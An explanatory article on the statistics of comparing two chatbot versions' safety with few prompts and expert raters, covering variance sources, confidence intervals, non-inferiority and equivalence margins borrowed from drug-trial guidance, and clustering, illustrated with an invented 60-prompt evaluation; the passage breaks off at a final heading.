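# Comparing the safety of two model versions with few prompts and expert raters

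## What is compared, and what can vary by chance

Developers often replace the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and each replacement raises the question of whether the new version is safer than the old one, or at least no less safe. A common way to find out is to send both versions the same test inputs (prompts) and have experts judge the responses. For example, if the prompts imitate users who hint at suicide or describe a delusion, the experts are psychiatrists, psychologists or other clinicians. The evaluators then count each version's unsafe responses and compare the counts.

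A language model draws each piece of its response at random from computed probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different responses. Evaluators usually collect one response per prompt from each version, hide which version it came from, and have several experts rate it against written criteria. The evaluators then combine the ratings, for instance by majority, into one panel verdict of safe or unsafe for each response. A version's unsafe rate is the share of prompts on which the verdict was unsafe. The version difference is the new version's unsafe rate minus the old version's, in percentage points. For example, a fall from 12% to 9% is a version difference of −3 points. A negative difference favours the new version.

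OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports a comparison of this kind. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses and found 39% to 52% fewer undesired ones from a new GPT-5 model than from the older GPT-4o. The sample sizes were 677 for severe mental-health symptoms, 630 for self-harm and suicide, and 507 for emotional reliance on the chatbot. These add up to roughly the number of responses reviewed, so there were presumably fewer distinct prompts.

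The same design can compare one model with and without an added safeguard. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026) gave five psychologists matched transcripts of simulated conversations, some with a safety layer on and some with it off, without telling them that there were two conditions. For one of the two models tested, the estimated probability of a proper response to a user at risk rose from 63% to 89% with the safety layer on.

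### Why these evaluations are small

Expert-rated safety comparisons rarely include thousands of questions, as automated benchmarks can, mainly because suitable experts are hard to find and their work takes time. For *SAFE-Teen*, a test of chatbots in conversations with teenagers, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) received over 100 applications through an open contract posting, interviewed 19 people, and hired seven clinicians after a paid work trial. Five more joined through earlier collaborations. The twelve clinicians wrote 106 scenarios and needed 11 rounds of review to settle the scoring criteria. The team then branched the scenarios into 983 variants and simulated 32,555 conversations. They used a language model to score the conversations because there were far more than twelve clinicians could read.

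When experts do rate everything, the number of ratings grows quickly. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, used only 90 prompts, but four models answered each one and three psychiatrists rated every response on eight factors, which made 8,640 ratings. Raters' fees may be a smaller burden than the administrative work. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), 27 raters completed 31 sessions at 65 dollars per session, about 2,000 dollars in all, but someone also had to check each rater's licence number by hand against a professional register.

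Prompts that can reveal a difference between the two versions are also scarce, because both versions would respond safely to most everyday messages. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. At that rate, a random sample of 10,000 messages would contain about five. Evaluators therefore write hard cases or search for them, and each one takes effort.

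### An invented evaluation

Suppose a developer has updated a chatbot and wants to know how the new version handles users in psychological distress. Clinicians write 20 scenarios and turn each into three prompts, for example by changing how openly the user describes the problem. The old and new versions each answer all 60 prompts once, giving 120 responses. Three clinicians rate each response, and the majority decides the panel verdict.

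| | New version unsafe | New version safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version unsafe | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Old version safe | 3 | 39 | 42 |
| Total | 9 | 51 | 60 |

The panel judged the old version unsafe on 18 prompts and the new one unsafe on 9. Both were unsafe on 6 prompts and neither on 39. The other 15 are discordant prompts, on which the panel judged only one version unsafe. This was the old version on 12 prompts and the new version on 3.

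### Where chance comes in

If the developer repeated the whole exercise with equal care, the numbers in the table would be different, so finding half as many unsafe responses is less conclusive than it looks.

The clinicians could have written 20 other scenarios that were just as good, and some of those would have suited the old version better. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a simple example in which two models answer 100 true-or-false questions, and one gets 50 right while the other gets 52. The number right has a standard deviation of about 5 from the choice of questions alone, so a gap of 2 means little, even if each model would repeat its answers exactly. Giving both versions the same prompts removes some of this luck, just as two students' marks are easier to compare when they sat the same exam. Some luck remains, because the chosen prompts may still happen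 to favour the new version.

The sampled response is another matter of luck. Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, submitted 30 prompts 100 times each to five chatbots, both through the consumer app and through the interface for software developers. Of the 300 combinations of prompt, chatbot and route, 78 gave a mixture of direct answers and refusals or deflections. ChatGPT's consumer app gave a direct answer to a question about getting hold of benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, in 49 runs out of 100. An evaluator who asked once would have recorded one outcome or the other, more or less by coin toss. (A direct answer isn't the same as an unsafe one: someone who asks for help with suicidal thoughts should get a direct answer.)

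Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, found something similar with 876 harmful requests. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got different safety labels across 20 runs that varied the random seed and the temperature, which controls how random the response is. Even at temperature zero, where the program always takes the most likely next piece, 5% to 12% of requests changed label. Larsen tested four small open models and used a language model as judge, so the percentages may not apply to a large commercial chatbot with clinicians as raters. Still, for at least one of the 27 unsafe verdicts in the invented table, a second try would probably have produced a safe response.

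Whether a response counts as unsafe also depends partly on who rates it. In the study by Jafari and colleagues, one psychiatrist gave 170 responses a score of 4 out of 5 for making the chatbot's limits clear, while another gave 163 of those same responses a 2. Experts can agree much better than this. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), three clinicians rated each conversation and reached an agreement of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But replacing one member of a panel of three can change the verdict whenever the other two disagree.

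A single rater may also judge the same borderline response differently at different times. Automated judges can be inconsistent too. Larsen traced at least 9 of one model's 81 label changes at temperature zero to the automated judge alone.

These sources of variation respond differently to a larger sample, and a little algebra shows how. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen set and splits the variance of the average score $\hat{\mu}$ into two parts:

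$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{\mu}) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of prompts. In a safety test, $x$ is a prompt's probability of an unsafe verdict, which varies between prompts, and $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of a single verdict on prompt $i$ around that probability. The first term comes from the choice of prompts and the second from sampling the responses. The same split applies to the difference between versions if each prompt's score is the new version's verdict minus the old version's. In one of Miller's examples, the prompts' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the first term is 1/12 and the second is 1/6, and two thirds of the variance comes from sampling. Wang measured both parts for pairs of real models, mostly on coding and mathematics tests, and found that the sampling part was typically larger.

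Inconsistency in a rater's judgments would add to the second term, and more prompts or repeated ratings would average it out. Consistent harshness shifts the verdicts on every prompt in the same direction, so averaging does not remove it. The formula has no term for this source of variation, even though a different panel might have applied a different standard.

### These prompts, or prompts like these

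"Is the new version safer?" can mean safer on exactly these 60 prompts, or safer on the population of prompts, the wider set of possible prompts that the 60 are supposed to represent.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026), report AI 800-3 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is built around this distinction. It defines benchmark accuracy as performance on a fixed set of test items, and generalized accuracy as performance on all potential items similar to those in the set. The report deals with correct answers, but the same distinction applies to unsafe rates.

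Uncertainty about the population is larger, because it includes the luck of the draw in choosing prompts. Imagine that both versions always gave the same response to the same prompt and that the panel never wavered. One run would then settle the first question for that panel: 18 unsafe against 9, with no margin of error at all. The second question would remain open, since another 60 prompts could have given other counts. In Miller's formula, fixing the prompts removes $\operatorname{Var}(x)$ and leaves only the sampling term. This can change a conclusion. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, notes that some pairs among the 22 models tested may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. (The authors also fit mixed models, which can narrow the wider intervals at the price of further assumptions.)

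Sometimes the fixed set is what matters. Wang's example is a driving test with published questions, and a safety team might have a list of known failures that it has promised to fix. The 60 prompts in the invented evaluation don't matter for their own sake. Even if they did, the data could not isolate the sampling term, because with a single response per prompt, a prompt that always fails can look the same as one that fails half the time.

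An evaluator who chooses the second question has to name the population the prompts represent, and hard prompts represent only other hard prompts. In its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, OpenAI explains that it built its new mental-health tests around cases its models were still getting wrong, and warns that the error rates are not representative of average use. No calculation can turn a rate on such prompts into a rate for ordinary conversations. Calculating an interval also assumes that the prompts were drawn more or less at random, but clinicians write them from their own experience. If the clinicians all overlook some kind of user, the interval will not widen to reflect the omission.

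### Standard error, confidence interval, p-value and power

The standard error measures how much an estimate, such as the version difference, would typically vary if one repeated the study in the same way. For a single unsafe rate $p$ from $n$ unrelated prompts, it is about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, or 3 percentage points for a rate of 10% on 100 prompts. An estimate with a small standard error can still be wrong, because unrepresentative prompts or lenient raters can shift every repetition in the same direction.

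A 95% confidence interval is a range of values for the true difference that fit the data reasonably well, often calculated as the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If all the assumptions hold, 95% of the intervals from a long series of studies will contain the true difference. This does not mean that any one published interval has a 95% chance of containing it (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016, *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*). A systematic review, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, found that a high proportion of people still overstate the certainty of such results. The 1.96 formula is also unreliable for small samples, and Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, advise against using it with fewer than a few hundred data points.

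The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the tested hypothesis, usually that the versions don't differ, and every other assumption of the analysis were true. It is not the probability that the versions are equally safe, or that chance alone produced the difference. Greenland and colleagues add that a large p-value is not evidence of equality, because data from a small study may fit "no difference" and a large difference about equally well.

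Power is the probability, calculated before a study, that the study will support a claim if the true difference has a stated size. It depends on that size, so the same 60 prompts might detect a very large improvement nearly every time but usually miss a modest one. Power is not the probability that a finished study reached the right conclusion. If a study with 90% power finds no significant difference, the chance that it missed a real one is not necessarily 10%.

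## Choosing the claim: safer, no less safe, or equivalent

To call two versions equally safe, an evaluator first has to decide how much worse the new one could be and still be acceptable, because a large p-value is not evidence of equality. The evaluator should set this margin before seeing the data.

The right claim depends on why the developer is changing the model. A developer who wants to advertise an improvement or show that a fix worked needs a superiority claim, meaning that the new version is safer than the old one. If the update has another purpose, such as lower cost or better coding, it is usually enough to claim non-inferiority, meaning that the new version is not less safe by more than the margin. An equivalence claim means that the versions differ by less than the margin in either direction. Few releases need this, because hardly anyone would object if the new version were much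 safer. It suits changes that should not affect behaviour, such as compressing a model to run on cheaper hardware.

### One interval, three rules

Let $D$ be the true version difference and $M$ the margin, both in percentage points. Each claim is the alternative hypothesis of a test, and the evaluator can make the claim only after using the data to reject the null hypothesis.

| Claim | Null hypothesis | Alternative hypothesis | Where the confidence interval must lie |
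|---|---|---|---|
| Superiority | $D \ge 0$ | $D < 0$ | Wholly below 0 |
| Non-inferiority | $D \ge M$ | $D < M$ | Wholly below $+M$ |
| Equivalence | $D \le -M$ or $D \ge M$ | $-M < D < M$ | Wholly between $-M$ and $+M$ |

A non-inferiority test reverses the usual burden of proof by starting from the assumption that the new version is worse by at least $M$. A study with very few prompts will probably fail to reject that assumption. With an ordinary significance test, which assumes that the versions don't differ, the same study will probably find no significant difference and make the new version look fine.

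These rules come from drug trials. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) sets them out in its draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) and applies all three to the same two-sided 95% interval, which limits the chance of a false claim to 2.5%. The margin for unsafe rates lies above zero, rather than below it as in most drug trials, because unsafe rates count failures instead of successes.

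Suppose the margin is 5 points. Here are five results that an evaluator might get:

| Result | Estimate | 95% interval | Safer? | No less safe? | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −9 | −14 to −4 | Yes | Yes | No |
| B | −3 | −9 to +3 | No | Yes | No |
| C | 0 | −4 to +4 | No | Yes | Yes |
| D | +1 | −7 to +9 | No | No | No |
| E | +2.5 | +1 to +4 | No | Yes | Yes |

"No" in this table means that the data don't support the claim, not that the claim is false. In result D, the clearest example, the new version could be 7 points safer or 9 points less safe, and the evaluator needs more data to tell which.

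The invented evaluation of 60 prompts resembles result A. The unsafe rate fell from 30% to 15%, and if the prompts were unrelated, the 95% interval would run from about −27 to −3 points. Three prompts from the same scenario are related, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The result supports a superiority claim, but only narrowly. If the versions had performed more alike, 60 prompts would have shown little. With the same 15 discordant prompts, the evaluator could have ruled out a 5-point loss only if at least 10 of them had favoured the new version, and no split of the 15 would have supported equivalence.

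### Significantly worse, but within the margin

The interval for Result E lies wholly above zero, so the new version is significantly less safe. It also lies wholly below 5, so the loss is smaller than the evaluator agreed to tolerate. Both findings are true, though they look contradictory, and an honest summary would include both.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) includes the same case among six sample results in *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016). This case becomes more likely as studies grow, because a narrow interval can fit between zero and the margin. Fleming (2007), in *Current issues in non-inferiority trials*, gives the example of a trial of celecoxib, a painkiller that doctors suspected of causing heart attacks and strokes. The trial aimed to rule out a 33% increase in cardiovascular deaths, heart attacks and strokes compared with naproxen,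 an older painkiller, and was planned to continue until 508 such events. With 1,000 events, it could have shown both that celecoxib was worse than naproxen and that it was not 33% worse. Fleming concludes that a successful non-inferiority trial shows that a treatment is not "unacceptably worse", which is a weaker claim than "at least as good".

Something similar has happened with language models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) studied scaffolds, programs that wrap a model, for example to let it use tools or have a second copy criticise its draft. Gringras ran six models on four safety benchmarks, with and without each of three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 responses, mostly by matching multiple-choice answers. The study plan set an equivalence margin of 2 points in advance.

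With a scaffold called ReAct, in which the model reasons step by step and can call tools, the share of safe responses was 0.8 points lower than without a scaffold. The 95% interval for this loss ran from 0.2 to 1.2 points, so the loss was statistically significant but well within the margin. The scaffold with a critic gave almost the same result. Gringras calls the ReAct effect "practically negligible". It amounts to one extra unsafe response in every 133, and since "unsafe" on these benchmarks includes failures such as a wrong answer to a factual question, the description seems fair. The same loss would be harder to dismiss if each extra unsafe response encouraged suicide.

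An average can also meet the equivalence margin when some of the results behind it do not. With the critic scaffold, GPT-5.2's safe share fell by 3.9 points and Llama 4's rose by 3.8, changes that partly cancelled out in the average. When Gringras tested the three scaffolds on each benchmark separately, only 4 of the 12 comparisons met the 2-point margin.

### Two one-sided tests, and the choice between 90% and 95%

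The null hypothesis for equivalence is that the new version is either at least $M$ points worse than the old one or at least $M$ points better. The standard procedure, two one-sided tests (TOST), tests each possibility separately. The evaluator can claim equivalence if both tests are significant, and the p-value for the claim is the larger of the two p-values.

Many researchers, including Gringras, run each test at the 5% level. This is the same as checking whether a 90% interval, which leaves 5% on each side, lies between the margins. Running two tests keeps the risk of a false claim of equivalence at no more than 5%, because the true difference can't be both above $+M$ and below $-M$. At most one of the two null hypotheses is therefore true, and the evaluator can wrongly reject only that one.

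EMA uses a 95% interval instead, so each test has a 2.5% error rate. The choice can change the result. If the estimate is 0 and the standard error is 2.8 points, the 90% interval (about −4.6 to +4.6) fits within a 5-point margin, but the 95% interval (about −5.5 to +5.5) doesn't.

Both are valid, but they carry different risks. For a safety claim the developer wants to make, 95% seems the better choice. Superiority claims normally use a 95% interval, and it would be odd to accept weaker evidence for "equally safe" than for "safer".

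EMA's text is still a draft. The agency took comments from 13 November 2025 to 31 May 2026, and in August 2026 its web page *Draft guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) still listed the status as "Draft: consultation closed". No final version seems to have appeared since. The final version will replace two older EMA documents, one from 2005 on choosing a margin and one from 2000 on switching between superiority and non-inferiority.

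### Setting the margin

The margin depends on how much harm people are willing to accept, so no formula can supply it. For safety outcomes, EMA asks for a clinical justification, such as an acceptable increase in risk, and recommends consulting experts or patient representatives if the evidence is limited. A margin is easier to judge as a count than as a percentage. On the 60 invented prompts, 5 percentage points means three more unsafe responses. The clinicians could review some typical failures and decide whether three more would be tolerable. Their answer would probably differ between a response that left out a crisis line and one that went along with a delusion.

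They would also need to know what users get in return. Fleming describes this trade-off for bivalirudin, a blood thinner that causes fewer major bleeds than the drugs it was meant to replace but may allow more heart attacks. The margin under discussion was a 19% increase in the odds of death, a heart attack or an urgent repeat procedure. At that limit, patients would suffer about 1.25 extra heart attacks for every 1.7 major bleeds avoided. Fleming argues that the margin should go no higher because heart attacks do irreversible damage. The trial could not rule out an increase of 32%, so bivalirudin would have failed under that margin.

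Under EMA's rules, a company also can't justify a wider margin with benefits it merely expects. It has to demonstrate the benefits in the trial, and the regulator then weighs them against any loss. Suppose a chatbot developer argues that a few more unsafe responses are acceptable because the new version refuses fewer harmless questions. By EMA's standard, the developer should keep the strict margin, measure refusals as well, and make the argument once it has both results.

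Fleming points out that it is inconsistent to call a loss acceptable if a gain of the same size would count as an important advance. If a developer would announce a 5-point fall in unsafe responses as a safety improvement, it can't treat a 5-point rise as trivial. The margin should therefore be smaller than the smallest improvement anyone would announce. It should also be small because each release can be worse than the last by up to the margin, and these losses can add up over several updates.

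A margin in percentage points also means little without the old version's unsafe rate. A rise of 10 points increases a 30% rate by a third but triples a 5% rate.

Suppose the old version is unsafe on 10 of 200 unrelated prompts and the new version on 20, including 4 on which both are unsafe. The unsafe rate rises by 5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.5 to 9.5. With a 10-point margin, the evaluator could declare the new version non-inferior even though it produced twice as many unsafe responses. An equivalence test with the same margin would be no better. The rate starts at 5% and can't fall by more than 5 points, so the test's lower limit of −10 would never rule anything out.

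Fleming makes a similar complaint about antibiotic trials. If the standard drug cures 80% of patients and the new one cures 70%, the cure rate falls by 10 points, but the share of patients who aren't cured rises by half. In a trial with a 15-point margin and 300 patients, the new drug would have an 18% chance of passing as non-inferior.

An alternative is a relative margin, which limits the ratio of the two unsafe rates. A limit of 1.2 would allow a rise from 5% to 6%, or from 30% to 36%. The whole confidence interval for the ratio then has to lie below 1.2. To claim equivalence, it also has to lie above 1/1.2, or about 0.83.

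A relative margin can be useful when a test is made of hard prompts. The unsafe rates on such a test don't apply to ordinary use, but the ratio between the two versions' rates may carry over better. It does so only if failures on ordinary prompts grow in about the same proportion, which the evaluator would have to assume. The drawback is that distinguishing an unsafe rate of 5% from one of 6% takes far more prompts than most expert-rated evaluations have.

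With 60 prompts, 15 of them discordant, and no real difference between the versions, the 95% interval would reach about 13 points either side of zero, so 13 points is roughly the smallest margin that the study could reasonably be expected to meet. EMA rejects choosing a margin because it is achievable. If a trial of feasible size can't rule out a loss that matters, the company should admit that it can't demonstrate non-inferiority.

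### What carries over from drug trials

The FDA recommends choosing a margin in two steps. Its guidance is for companies that test a new drug against an existing one because giving patients a placebo would be unethical. Without a placebo group, the company has to show indirectly that the new drug works at all.

The first step is to estimate M1, the entire effect of the existing drug compared with placebo, from earlier trials. If the new drug is worse than the existing one by less than M1, it must still be better than placebo. The second step is to choose M2, a smaller margin that preserves as much of the effect as doctors consider important. In an example from EMA, the 95% interval for the existing drug's advantage over placebo runs from 10 to 16, so the cautious value for M1 is 10. A margin of 4 would preserve at least (10 − 4)/10, or 60%, of the advantage.

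M1 is of little use for comparing versions of a chatbot. The closest thing to a placebo would be a model without safety training, and hardly anyone doubts that a new release is safer than that. The resulting margins could also be far too large. If the untrained model were unsafe on 90% of prompts and the old version on 30%, M1 would be about 60 points. A margin that preserved half of this effect would allow the new version to be unsafe on 60% of prompts. EMA similarly warns that, for drugs, a large benefit from the existing treatment doesn't make a large loss of benefit acceptable.

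M1 also depends on the existing drug working as well now as it did in the earlier trials. Fleming gives the example of the antibiotic vancomycin. In patients whose bacteria have become resistant to it, vancomycin and a new antibiotic might look equally good when both are useless. Chatbot evaluators can mostly avoid this problem by running the old version again on the same prompts as the new one and giving both sets of responses to the same raters. The problem comes back if they save money by taking the old version's unsafe rate from an earlier report that used different prompts and a different panel.

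M2 transfers well to model comparisons, since it is a judgement about how much loss people can accept. But a developer can't cite FDA to support a particular safety margin, because FDA says its guidance makes no recommendations for evaluating a drug's safety. EMA's draft does cover safety comparisons.

### Could the study have found a difference?

Two versions may get similar results because they are equally safe, or because the evaluation was not sensitive enough to tell them apart. FDA says similar results in a drug trial can mean "either that both drugs were effective or that neither was effective", so a 1985 FDA rule requires the study report to assess whether the study could have detected a difference. This ability is called assay sensitivity.

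Using easy prompts is the simplest way to make the comparison unable to detect a difference in safety. If both versions respond safely to all 60 prompts, the observed difference is zero, which is within any margin. But harmless prompts, such as requests for recipes, would give the same result even if one version were less safe.

Careless rating has a similar effect. If the panel gives the wrong verdict one time in five, at random, a true difference of 10 points shrinks to 6. These errors also widen the interval. The randomness of the model's own responses widens the interval without shrinking the difference, so it makes every claim harder to support.

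The choice of analysis can also hide a difference. An evaluator might drop every prompt on which the raters disagreed, or count all disputed responses as safe. If the new version's failures are mostly borderline, either choice would hide them. EMA objects to similar methods for handling missing data, because filling the gaps in both groups from the same source makes the groups look more alike. It also prefers measurements on a scale to yes-or-no outcomes, which are less sensitive. For a chatbot, a severity score from each clinician might reveal a decline in safety that a safe-or-unsafe rating would not show.

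An evaluation that is poor at detecting differences favours a claim of non-inferiority or equivalence, but not superiority, because it tends to miss real improvements rather than create false ones. Developers who want to show superiority therefore have more reason to use difficult prompts and careful raters than those who only want to show non-inferiority, so readers should look more closely at how the evaluator ran a non-inferiority study.

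The best way to check that the panel can detect a less safe version is to include a third version known to be worse. In drug trials, the corresponding design adds a placebo group alongside the two drugs. EMA considers this scientifically ideal but often hard to justify, because some patients go without an effective treatment. That objection doesn't apply to a chatbot evaluation with invented prompts, since no patient receives the bad responses. The third version could be an older release with documented failures, or the current model with its safety layer switched off, as in the study by Areias and colleagues. The evaluator mixes the third version's responses with the others without telling the raters. If the panel fails to find the third version less safe, the evaluator has no basis for claiming that the new version is as safe as the old.

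In the invented evaluation, this would add 60 responses and 180 individual ratings, increasing both totals by half. Ideally, the third version would also be worse by about the size of the margin. If it encourages every user's delusions, any panel will notice, and the evaluator learns only that the study can detect extreme failures. However, few developers will have a version whose defect is known so precisely.

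*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) used this sort of check in a study on a different subject. Ferrara altered the internal computation of eight language models and asked them whether anything had changed. None did better than guessing. The test might have been unable to detect the ability to notice such changes, so Ferrara also trained one model to report them and gave it the same test. That model correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones, in cases it had not seen during training. The test could therefore detect a strong form of the ability, but it might still have missed a weak one.

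Without a third version, the evaluator can at least compare the old version's unsafe rate with earlier results. If the old version gave unsafe responses to 30% of similar prompts last year and 8% this time, the prompts have probably become easier or the raters more lenient. EMA asks for this kind of comparison in trials without a placebo group, and asks that the study protocol include a plan for it.

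### Changing the claim afterwards

An evaluator who planned to test for non-inferiority can also claim superiority if the interval lies entirely below zero. The superiority test is the same test with a margin of zero, so any interval that passes it also passes the non-inferiority test. The chance of making any false claim stays at 2.5% as long as the evaluator tests for superiority only after showing non-inferiority. EMA still wants both tests in the original plan, particularly if the study will also make claims about secondary outcomes, because each additional claim is another chance of error.

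Switching from superiority to non-inferiority is much harder to justify than the reverse. Suppose an evaluator hopes to show that the new version is safer, but the estimate is −2 points with an interval from −8 to +4. If the plan contained no margin, the evaluator can now choose 5 points and claim that the new version is non-inferior. If the interval had ended at +6, a margin of 7 might have seemed just as reasonable. EMA calls this switch rarely acceptable and notes that it is often an attempt to rescue a failed trial. The evaluator can avoid the problem by writing a margin into the plan at the start, even when superiority is the main goal.

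*PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) compared two methods of altering a model's internal activity to change how often it attempts harmful actions with software tools. The intervals for the difference between the methods all included zero, and the team correctly wrote that this established neither superiority nor equivalence. After a reviewer suggested an equivalence margin of 7 points, the team tested five comparisons, using 98% intervals to allow for making five claims at once. All five intervals fell within the margin. The team openly labelled this result exploratory, because they had already seen the outcomes and had no independent evidence that 7 points was negligible.

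That caution was justified, because in one of the three models each method changed the rate of harmful actions by only about 6 or 7 points. A method that did nothing could therefore have come within 7 points of one that worked, and M1 is meant to prevent this mistake. The result was also close for another model. In their main analysis, Bonás and colleagues had used stricter intervals to allow for 18 comparisons, and one of those intervals reached −7.01.

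Ferrara took a different approach and reported the tightest margin that the data would support. For a version difference with estimate $\hat{D}$ and standard error SE, and with each one-sided test at the 5% level, this would be

$$M_{\min} = |\hat{D}| + 1.645 \times \text{SE}$$

which is the end of the 90% interval that lies further from zero. Ferrara's models scored 0.07 percentage points above guessing, on a measure where guessing scores 50% and a perfect result is 100%. The tightest margin was 0.15 points, based on more than 11,000 pairs of trials. That is far more informative than "no significant difference", because readers learn how large an undetected effect could be.

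EMA is wary of drawing conclusions from the observed interval in this way. It amounts to repeating the test with smaller and smaller margins until it fails, and it can raise the error rate in a study that also tests secondary outcomes. If the tightest margin the new version meets is 9 points, someone still has to decide whether a 9-point loss of safety is acceptable. For a small expert-rated evaluation, it makes sense to report both whether the new version met the margin set in advance and the largest loss of safety that the data can't rule out. Readers who prefer a stricter margin can then apply it to the same interval.

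## Choosing prompts and counting the independent ones

The interval of −27 to −3 points for the invented evaluation assumes the 60 prompts are independent, but they come from only 20 scenarios. If the new version responds safely to one prompt about a user who has stopped taking lithium, it will probably respond safely to the other two from that scenario, so those two add less information than the first.

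Statisticians call a group of related results a cluster. This evaluation has clusters at two levels: the three ratings of one response, and the three prompts from one scenario. Several responses to one prompt would also form a cluster. An evaluator who ignores either level will report more certainty than the data support.

### Why 60 prompts and three raters are not 180 observations

The clinicians gave each version 180 ratings, but these ratings are not independent, because all three clinicians rated the same responses. If they always agreed, the second and third ratings of each response would add no information. Using $n = 180$ in the formula for the standard error would still shrink the standard error of the version difference from 6.2 points to about 3.6.

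Real raters sometimes disagree, so extra ratings add some information. How much they add depends on the intraclass correlation, $\rho$, which is the share of the variance that lies between groups. It is 0 if results from the same group are no more alike than results from different groups, and 1 if results within each group are identical.

Suppose each group has $m$ results, each with variance $\sigma^2$. The variance of their sum contains $m$ terms of $\sigma^2$, one for each result, and $m(m-1)$ terms of $\rho\sigma^2$, one for each ordered pair. This adds up to $m\sigma^2[1 + (m-1)\rho]$, whereas independent results would give only $m\sigma^2$. The factor in brackets is the design effect, and dividing the number of results by it gives the effective sample size:

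$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{\text{design effect}}$$

In the study of suicide-risk detection described earlier, agreement among three clinicians was 0.77. If we use that as a rough value of $\rho$, the design effect for three ratings per response is 2.54, so 180 ratings of 60 responses are equivalent to about 71 responses with one rating each.

The simplest solution is to reduce the data to one number per prompt before analyzing it. The panel verdict does this for ratings. If the evaluator collects several responses per prompt, Miller recommends averaging their scores and computing the standard error from the averages. Neither step removes a rater-by-version effect, because the same three people rated everything.

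### Three prompts from one scenario

After this step the invented evaluation has 60 numbers, one difference for each prompt. The difference is −1 if the panel judged only the old version unsafe, +1 if it judged only the new one unsafe, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the 15 discordant prompts are spread over the scenarios like this:

| Number of scenarios | Discordant prompts in each | Scenario total |
|---|---|---|
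| 1 | 3, all favouring the new version | −3 |
| 3 | 2, both favouring the new version | −2 |
| 3 | 1, favouring the new version | −1 |
| 11 | None | 0 |
| 1 | 1, favouring the old version | +1 |
| 1 | 2, both favouring the old version | +2 |

No scenario has discordant prompts pointing in opposite directions, which suggests that prompts from one scenario tend to go the same way. Miller's clustered standard error for a paired difference takes this into account:

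$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i}(d_{ic}-\bar d)\Big)^2}$$

Here $d_{ic}$ is the difference on prompt $i$ of scenario $c$, and $\bar d$ is the average difference, −0.15. The ordinary formula squares each prompt's deviation from the average, while the clustered formula adds up the deviations within each scenario before squaring. Three equal deviations in the same direction within a scenario therefore contribute $3^2 = 9$ times the square of one deviation instead of 3 times, while deviations in opposite directions cancel.

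For these data the sum under the root is 24.95, so the standard error is 8.3 points instead of 6.2. The ratio of the two variances is about 1.8, which corresponds to $\rho = 0.4$:

$$1 + (3-1)\times 0.4 = 1.8, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{60}{1.8} \approx 33$$

The 60 prompts provide about as much information as 33 unrelated ones. The estimate is still −15 points, but 1.96 standard errors is now 16 points, so the 95% interval includes zero and the results no longer support the narrow superiority claim.

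The relevant $\rho$ is the correlation between the version differences, and the correlation for a single version's unsafe rate may be a poor estimate of it. For example, if both versions fail on all three prompts of a hard scenario, their unsafe rates will be strongly clustered, but the three differences are all zero.

In 2024, Miller calculated how much clustering can increase the standard error of a single score. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the naive one. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems in ten languages each, the ratio was 1.88. Its square is a design effect of about 3.5, so the 2,500 questions were worth roughly 700 independent ones. But the ratio was only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test, so an evaluator can't tell from a test's layout alone how much the clustering matters.

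### What counts as a cluster

Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) advises clustering on the unit of randomization, meaning whatever the evaluator drew or wrote independently. In the invented evaluation, that unit is the scenario. Clustering by scenario also accounts for any similarity among responses to the same prompt, because each prompt belongs to only one scenario.

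Sometimes the scenarios themselves fall into clusters. If five clinicians each wrote four scenarios, one clinician's four may resemble each other. In *Cluster-Robust Inference*, a guide for economists, MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) explain that clustering too finely generally produces far too many false positives. Clustering too coarsely wastes power and, with few clusters, can also produce false positives. One of their rules of thumb is to use whichever level gives the largest standard error. With only five clinicians, though, that standard error would be very uncertain.

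If the evaluator fixed the topics in advance, differences between topics don't make the result vary from one repeat of the study to the next. Suppose the plan calls for ten scenarios about suicide and ten about delusions. The unsafe rate may differ greatly between the two topics, but every repeat would have the same mix. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) shows how easily fixed topics can be confused with clusters. Qiu treated combinations of subject and difficulty on the mathematics test MATH-500 as if they were clusters. The design-effect formula predicted fairly well how much scores would vary when the mix changed at random, but when Qiu held the mix fixed, ordinary confidence intervals were wide enough.

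### More scenarios or more variants

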